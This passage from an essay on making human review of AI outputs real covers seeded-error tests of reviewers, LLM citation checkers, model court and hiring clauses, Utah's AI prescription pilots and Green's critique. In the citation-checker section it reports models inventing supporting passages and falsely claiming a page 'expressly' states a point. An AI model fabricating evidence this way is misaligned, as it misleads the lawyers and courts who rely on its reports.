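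If the second reviewer finds 20 errors in the sample and the first had caught 12 of them, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 60%. This is probably too generous, because some errors are hard enough that both reviewers miss them. Samples will also usually contain fewer errors. A 10% sample of 600 applications contains 60 files, and if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, only three of them contain an error, which is too few to judge a reviewer.

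### What 14 out of 20 means

Seeding solves this shortage by adding known errors to the reviewer's ordinary work, so the organization can count how many the reviewer catches.

Suppose an employer plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches 14, an estimated detection rate of 70%. The Wilson method gives a range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well. If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

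(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20 errors, the plausible range for their detection rate is about 48% to 85%. The reviewer may be missing half of all errors or only one in seven.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
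| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

If a regulator required a detection rate of 80%, neither a score of 14 out of 20 nor a score of 18 would prove whether the reviewer met the standard. A small test can identify someone who catches almost nothing, but it can't rank competent reviewers.

Larger tests take time. If one file in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 42 files a day will receive 20 planted errors in about five weeks and 100 in nearly six months. An employer could get an answer much sooner by combining the results of ten reviewers. This would fairly test the working arrangements as a whole, though a good average could hide one reviewer who approves everything.

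The score also depends on which errors the employer plants. A reviewer who catches 95% of nonexistent cases but only 40% of misstated holdings would average about 68% on a test with ten of each, and 84% on a test with 16 nonexistent cases and four misstated holdings. An employer who wants a good result therefore has a reason to plant mostly obvious errors. A regulator should ask for separate figures for each type of error, and for the number of correct outputs the reviewer rejected.

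Planted errors can do harm if nobody removes them in time. The EDPS recommends injecting them regularly and recording reviewers' accuracy and speed, but only where this would not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance. A bank can hold back a test file before a refusal letter goes out. Planting a false case in a brief due that afternoon would be reckless, so a law firm would do better to use drafts from closed matters, mixed into its normal work.

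### Checklists and tests

The EDPS checklist includes most of these methods. It also suggests periodically testing how well people decide without the software, rotating them between tasks, and commissioning independent audits that cover the reviewers as well as the system. After a failure, the institution should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. But the checklist sets no minimum detection rate, so an institution could meet the item on performance indicators even if those indicators showed that its reviewers caught very little.

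*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a general weakness of checklists. An auditor can easily confirm that a system has a stop button or that someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, but neither fact shows that the reviewer would notice an error. The paper describes an alternative, an empirical test in which reviewers oversee a system for a set period while researchers measure whether the reviewers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare arrangements, such as two ways of displaying explanations, to see which helps reviewers more.

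Such tests are expensive and need people trained in experimental methods. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and it's unclear how often an organization should repeat the test when its software or staff change. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test where the result is unclear. That would keep costs down, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Cigna, for example, could have ticked boxes for a qualified doctor, a right to refuse and a signature on every denial.

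They also warn that without concrete standards, an organization can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. It has less room to do this if it writes down its expected detection rate before the test.

A broader framework came from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding levels:

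- handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits
- error detection, where a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them
- synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone

Seeded errors measure the middle level. Measuring synergy requires knowing the accuracy of the software alone, the people alone and both together. A team can catch many errors and still lack synergy. In one of the medical trials described earlier, clinicians working with the AI scored slightly lower than the AI did alone.

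Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors the system, what information they receive, what they may do about a problem and how they document their reasons. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other, much as the signers in *Lexos* did. The template could expose a bad arrangement before anyone relies on it, but a completed template doesn't show that the overseers catch errors. The researchers list methods for evaluating oversight among the open problems.

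### Asking an author to explain the work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a different kind of evidence. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work, mainly "to make sure that the authors understand the result". STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI.

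The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and should be visible. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

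A 20-minute video of an author explaining a proof is harder to fake than a signature, since an author who has never read the proof will struggle to explain it. Yet the author could read aloud a script written by AI, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. One author can also present for the whole team, so the video is little evidence that the others reviewed the proof. Even an author who understands the proof may not have checked every line.

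The number of videos is another problem. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee calls its new policies experiments, and authors won't learn its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say whether reviewers learn anything from the videos that they couldn't learn from the papers.

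A judge could run a shorter version of this test at a hearing. For a brief with 30 authorities, the judge could pick three at random and ask the lawyer what each court decided and why the decision matters to the case. A lawyer who had read just 15 of the 30 would have about an 11% chance of being asked only about those 15. The test would catch someone like LoDuca. It would be less fair to a lawyer who read everything carefully six months earlier, so the judge should let the lawyer consult notes.

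### What software can check

Software is best at questions it can settle by comparing text. It can check whether a citation exists, whether the case name matches the volume and page, and whether the quoted words appear in the decision. But the results depend on the quality of the database. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 real citations that returned no result on CourtListener, the free database run by the Free Law Project. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

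False alarms were common. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted, but only 41% of the items it flagged were real errors. With the Opus 4.8 model, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the items it flagged were real errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error. Real briefs probably have a lower error rate, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

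Some of the failures resembled those of human reviewers. GPT-5 sometimes stopped before it had checked every citation, or used up its allotted steps repeating searches that had already failed. But it found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs written before chatbots became common.

It is harder to check whether a real case supports a claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations on about 2,750 citations from court opinions and briefs. Some citations were correct, and in others Verma had substituted a different case or changed only the page number. Verma gave each model the passage and the cited text and asked whether the text supported the claim.

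The models caught 93% to 100% of citations replaced with an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The wrong-page figures may be slightly too low, because a wrong page sometimes supports the claim by chance. The best models available by December 2026 are newer than those in both studies and may do better.

The explanations are a bigger concern for reviewers, because a busy lawyer might well accept a false one. In one case, the brief attributed a quotation about reading statements in context to a page that discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a supporting passage. Verma found that in roughly two-thirds of such misses, the model wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that was not there.

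Many of these mistakes were avoidable without a better language model. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the brief contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have found the problem. Telling the models to check the page more strictly also helped, but it made them flag more valid citations. For GPT-5.4 on briefs, detection rose from 64% to 91%, while false alarms rose from 15% to 24% of valid citations.

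Citation checkers are already in use outside the laboratory. Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan, and he reports that it found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations in a self-represented plaintiff's brief in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, where a federal court had not established whether the brief contained invented material. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced another tool for lawyers in October. Liu and colleagues suggest that law clerks could use such systems to screen filings, but there seem to be few public examples of courts doing this routinely.

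### Dividing the work without trusting the checker

There is a good case for leaving existence checks to software, which can check every citation in every draft and leaves a record. This saves only about half an hour on a brief with 30 authorities, but the larger gain is that the check no longer depends on a tired or careless lawyer remembering to do it. People could then spend their time on whether the cases support the argument and whether the argument is any good. As Hicks points out, AI's mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client, which no citation lookup will reveal.

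Reviewers may treat a clean result as proof that the whole citation is sound. Suppose three of the 30 authorities don't support the brief, and a checker catches 83% of the unsupported citations and wrongly flags 12% of the valid ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on wrong pages in briefs. It would flag about six authorities. Reading only those would take about 50 minutes instead of four hours, so reviewers would be strongly tempted to skip the rest. But if the checker's misses are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one unsupported citation gets through.

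Showing the reviewer less would reduce the temptation. The tool could report "case found" and "quotation found on page 322", with a link to the page, and leave blank whether the case supports the claim until the reviewer has answered. If the tool offers its own opinion on support, the reviewer should record a view first, as the trainee teachers did in Yan's experiment.

An organization could test whether human review works by planting unsupported citations that the checking software is known to pass. If reviewers catch most of the errors the software flags but almost none of the planted ones, they are checking only the citations it flags.

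## How to draft a requirement that secures a real check

These methods help only if a rule requires someone to use them, and many rules are little more than a sentence long. Suppose a court adopts the rule "AI-generated content must be reviewed by a human." LoDuca could claim he complied in *Mata*, because he read the filing for flow before signing it. Cooper could claim the same in *Lexos*, where he read both briefs without looking anything up.

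### Rebuilding the one-line rule

A requirement to review "AI-generated content" is hard to follow because the reviewer has to know which content that is. Ridgeway, McClinton, Cooper and Cranford didn't know that anyone had used AI. Florida avoided this problem by writing its rule about citations. A drafter can do the same and require the reviewer to confirm that each source exists, contains the quoted words, supports the sentence that cites it and remains good law. For a decision about a person, the reviewer should examine that person's case, even if the software ranked it so low that no one would otherwise open it.

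The reviewer also needs something to compare the output with. For a citation, this is the text in an official publication or an established database. Medicine has no equally simple standard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, should need access to the patient's existing health record. A physician who sees only the patient's answers in an app can check whether they support a renewal, but not whether the patient forgot to mention another drug.

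A rule requiring human review should replace "a human" with a named person who has passed a test with planted errors. It needs to set a time for the review, through either a handover deadline or a caseload limit. It must also let the reviewer stop the output, and require a record that connects each conclusion to its evidence.

Last, the requirement should add a consequence for the signers of a brief, or for the employer or bank that sets its reviewers' workload. An employer or bank should also have to stop using the software if its reviewers can't catch the errors.

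### A clause for documents with citations

The numbers in brackets are starting points for a court or regulator to adjust.

1. This rule covers every citation in a court filing, whether or not anyone used AI.
2. The signers must name one person to check each citation. That person may not be the one who supplied it, unless they are working alone.
3. The checker must open the source in an official publication or a database on the court's list, which must include a free one. The checker must confirm that the source exists, contains any quoted words, supports the sentence that cites it and remains good law. Text from an AI tool does not count as the source.
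4. The checker must hold a law licence and have passed the bar's citation test within the past [three] years. People without lawyers may check their own filings without taking the test.
5. The checker must receive the final text at least [two] full working days before filing. Anyone who later adds or changes a citation must send it back to the checker. In an emergency, the signers may file on time if they mark each unchecked citation and finish the check within [three] days.
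6. The signers must remove any citation that the checker refuses. No one may penalize a checker for an honest refusal.
7. The checker must keep a table listing each citation, the passage that supports it, the database, the checker's name and the time of the check. The signers must hand it over within [two] working days if the court or an opponent asks.
8. Signers who learn of a false citation must correct it within [two] working days and pay the reasonable costs of whoever found it. The court may excuse an honest mistake if the table shows a real check. It must refer a lawyer to the bar for failing to produce a table or for inventing one.

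Item 8 gives opponents a reason to check the citations. The California court in *Noland* removed that reason by refusing to award fees. The table should also raise fewer privacy concerns than Judge Kang's records of AI use, since it contains no prompts. But at a minute per citation, it would take half an hour for the brief with 30 authorities in the earlier example, using up the last of the time that AI saved.

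### A clause for decisions about people

This version puts most of the duties on the organization.

1. An organization may not use an AI output to refuse, end or reduce someone's job, home, loan, benefit or insurance payment until a named reviewer has examined that person's case. This includes people whom the software left off a shortlist.
2. The reviewer must work from the person's own documents and from criteria that the organization wrote down beforehand. The reviewer must record a provisional decision before seeing the output, unless the trial in item 3 shows that another order catches more errors.
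3. Before using the tool, the organization must run a trial with at least [100] planted errors, mixed with correct outputs, at the speed it intends to work. It may go ahead only if its reviewers catch at least [80%] of the errors and wrongly change no more than [5%] of the correct outputs.
4. Each reviewer must pass a test on this tool, and must pass a new one whenever the tool changes substantially.
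5. No reviewer may work faster on average than the pace of the trial, or do other tasks while reviewing.
6. Reviewers may change any decision without a manager's approval. If the organization dismisses or disadvantages a reviewer within [12] months of an override, it must prove that it had another reason.
7. The organization must record which documents the reviewer opened, both decisions, the reasons and the time taken.
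8. The organization must keep planting errors in ordinary work, without letting a planted case affect a real person, and report the combined results to the regulator.
9. If reviewers catch fewer than [80%] of the latest [100] planted errors, the organization must stop using the tool for these decisions and reopen its refusals since the last satisfactory result. Any penalty falls on the organization.
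10. Anyone who receives an adverse decision may ask for a fresh review by a different person.

The numbers in item 9 would sometimes give the wrong result. A team that catches 85% of errors in the long run would catch fewer than 80 out of 100 about 7% of the time, while a team that catches 70% would reach 80 about 2% of the time. Larger batches would make both mistakes less common, but a bad arrangement would take longer to detect.

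Item 1 takes the most work, because an employer that rejects nearly all of its 1,000 applicants would have to examine nearly all of them properly. Some employers would stop using software to reject people, which may be the right outcome.

### Four failures under the first clause

In *Lexos*, the clause would probably have prevented the errors. Seth supplied the citations, so the team would have had to choose someone else to check them. Cooper, the most likely choice, got the drafts on the due date, so the team would have had to ask for an extension or file with every citation marked as unchecked. If he had looked in *Liquid Dynamics* for a passage that supported the brief, he would have found that the case contradicted it.

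The clause would probably have worked in *Johnson* too. Cranford didn't check the citations that his supervisor Reeves added, some of them in unmarked edits. Each new citation would have lacked a row in the table, and Reeves could not have been the one to check his own additions. The protection in item 6 might have mattered, since Cranford would have had to tell a superior that five citations were false.

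In *Mata*, the clause would probably have exposed the errors sooner. LoDuca might have ignored this duty as he ignored the existing one, but Avianca's lawyers could have demanded the table in mid-March, when they failed to find the decisions. LoDuca would then have had two days to produce it, whereas Schwartz did not admit the truth until May 25.

The clause would not have changed Wilson's later filing in Louisiana. She had already had to apologize to Judge Aycock, and she still didn't check her work. She practises alone, so no colleague would have noticed a missing table. An opponent could have asked for the table, but only after the false citations had reached the court.

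This test is easy to pass, because anyone who writes a clause with these cases in mind will make it fit them. A comparison between judges, like the one suggested for certification orders, would be fairer.

### Utah counts the reviews

A mandate in Utah specifies how much review is required. In autumn 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering adults there AI-issued initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. A physician then reviews only a weekly sample until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

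An inspector could easily check whether the company had reviewed the required number of prescriptions, but would find it harder to tell whether each review was real. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, that fee pays for about two minutes a month. The company may subsidize the first stages, but a drafter should ask who pays for the review.

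Nolla's figures can be used to roughly test the reviewers. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations. If the true disagreement rate is 4%, a physician should reject about four of the first 100 prescriptions and would have only about a 2% chance of rejecting none. A perfect approval record would therefore justify examining how the physician worked. It would help if the physician were independent of the company, but one of the overseeing physicians is also Nolla's chief medical advisor.

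A hundred reviews can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, there is an 82% chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake, and a 37% chance that the first 500 include none. The weekly sample has the same weakness, so a drafter should specify its size too. If it were 20 prescriptions, each week's sample would have only an 18% chance of containing an error that affects one patient in 100.

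The number of reviews should also depend on the variety of the software's outputs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that Doctronic's software can renew 192 drugs. Physicians review its output before it takes effect for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. If each patient renewed one drug, the first stage would average only 1.3 reviews per drug. Common drugs would get many reviews and some drugs might get none, so a rule could require a minimum number of reviews for each group of similar drugs.

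Utah also made later stages of the Doctronic pilot depend on results. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the company must demonstrate consistent safety while physicians approve every renewal before it can move to the next stage. Complex or conflicting cases go to a physician, and the state can cancel the pilot. Demonstrated safety is a better trigger for the next stage than a patient count alone, but a drafter should define "consistent safety" before the results come in.

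Utah's contract with Nolla has strong liability terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. It also makes the company's safety protocol binding. But a state can waive only its own law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

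### Detailed rules or open standards

The model clauses are mostly rules, with fixed duties and numbers. The EU AI Act's requirement of "effective" oversight is a standard, so a company has to work out what that means in its situation, and a court decides later whether the company was right.

Detailed rules take more time per lawyer in small firms. If setting up the checking procedure takes any firm 40 hours, that is a working week for a lawyer practising alone, but 24 minutes per lawyer in a firm of 100. Exempting small firms would defeat the purpose of the rules, though, because such firms made up most of Pfefferkorn's sample. The bar can reduce the setup time by supplying the test and a blank table.

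Open standards also take a lot of work to apply, because someone has to turn them into instructions. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the AI Act's main technical requirements into guiding questions for recruitment software. A large bank can spare staff for this, but a small recruitment agency probably can't. Punzi and colleagues also point out that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model may not get the technical information it needs. A trial with planted errors can still show whether reviewers catch mistakes, even if nobody can explain what causes them.

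Rules also go out of date. The citation clause should last fairly well because it doesn't define AI, but its database list and time limits will need revision. A legislator could put them in a schedule that the regulator reviews every year. Utah's contract with Nolla similarly lets the parties amend the safety protocol in writing.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a lawyer could ask a chatbot to fill in the table. In Verma's tests, models sometimes invented the passage that supposedly supported a citation. The judge or opponent would have to open a few sources to detect this, though the table would show them where to look.

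The best compromise is probably a general duty to carry out an effective check, with the detailed clause as one accepted way to meet it. A firm that follows the clause would be presumed to comply unless evidence shows that its check was a sham. A firm that uses a different method would have to show that the method catches at least as many errors. Small or unusual organizations would then have some freedom without having to guess what a court will want.

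### Less review where less can go wrong

A drafter can also reduce costs by matching the review to the harm.

| What the output does | Example | Review due |
|---|---|---|
| Causes little harm and is easy to correct | An internal research memo | A random sample, plus planted errors |
| Goes to a court | A brief | The citation clause |
| Harms a person's interests | Refusing a loan | The clause for decisions about people |
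| Could do serious harm, and reviewers can't reliably catch the errors | An arrest based only on a face match | None, because the law bars the use |

The tier should depend on how the organization uses the output, whereas the AI Act relies mainly on the use the provider intended. If someone pastes an internal memo into a brief, as happened with the outline in *Lacey*, the memo should move up a tier.

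Utah's stages add a second way to adjust the amount of review, by reducing it as evidence builds up. A drafter who copies them should also require full review to resume if the company replaces the model or the weekly sample reveals a serious error, with a physician approving every prescription before it goes out.

### Green's objection

A deeper objection is that people often can't provide the oversight a rule requires, no matter how carefully the rule is written. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on such oversight. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

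Green argues that the research doesn't support any of these approaches. London police trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they introduced new bias by making harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

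An agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks that judging a prediction is harder than making one, and that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

The second half of the objection is that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since the score is pointless if it can't change a sentence, and if it can, using it needs a better justification than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

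Something similar happened in Utah. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state made it, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused, saying the program was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That may have been true, but neither the state nor the board could know it without evidence that the physicians were catching errors.

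### Institutional oversight

Green doesn't propose removing the human reviewer and letting the software decide alone. The alternative is to make the agency justify the whole arrangement before it starts. It would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it would be wrong even if the software were accurate. It would then consider how far the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Green combines these two questions as follows:

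| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would test them together, usually with laypeople first and then with the professionals who will use the software. It would also plan how to monitor them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's published report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

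One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions about people. A lawyer can check whether a case exists without writing better than a chatbot. The objection is therefore much weaker against the citation clause than against the clause for hiring and credit decisions.

The evidence on predictions is also mixed. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also considers it promising to have people decide before they see the output, and Yan's later experiment with trainee teachers supports that idea. These results suggest testing each arrangement, as Green proposes. The second model clause requires such testing and adds a duty to stop when reviewers miss too much.

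Institutional approval can also be nominal. A council can approve a 200-page report that nobody has read, and the company may have changed the software before the vote. Green's process is also designed for governments. A law firm has no electorate, and a regulator could not hold a hearing every time a bank buys a tool.

A more demanding requirement for human review makes it easier to defend the legitimacy of an AI use that should never have started. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to allow the use before they write the requirement.

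### When to restrict the use instead

Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, according to Green. Of 1,000 matches, 960 would then be false and 40 true. Even if reviewers caught 90% of the false matches and kept every true one, 96 false and 40 true matches would remain, so about 70% would still be wrong. The department needs much better software or has to stop using the system.

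A drafter should restrict the use when any of these is true:

- The reviewer has nothing independent to compare the output with.
- Reviewers miss too many errors in a realistic trial, or nobody can run one because people disagree about the right answers.
- The harm is serious and happens before anyone can review the output.
- A proper check costs more than the organization will pay.
- The use would be wrong even if the software made no mistakes.

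A requirement can restrict a use without banning it. Much of the protection in Nolla's pilot comes from its narrow scope, because the software can choose only from approved treatments and can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. A bank could let software approve loans but leave every refusal to someone who hasn't seen the software's score. This would protect applicants from a wrong refusal, though the bank would still need to check that the software wasn't approving loans people couldn't repay.

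A restriction is rarely necessary for citations, because the reviewer can open the source. A judge dealing with someone like Wilson could instead require a completed table with every filing, which would be easier to enforce than a ban on AI because nobody would have to prove how she wrote the text.
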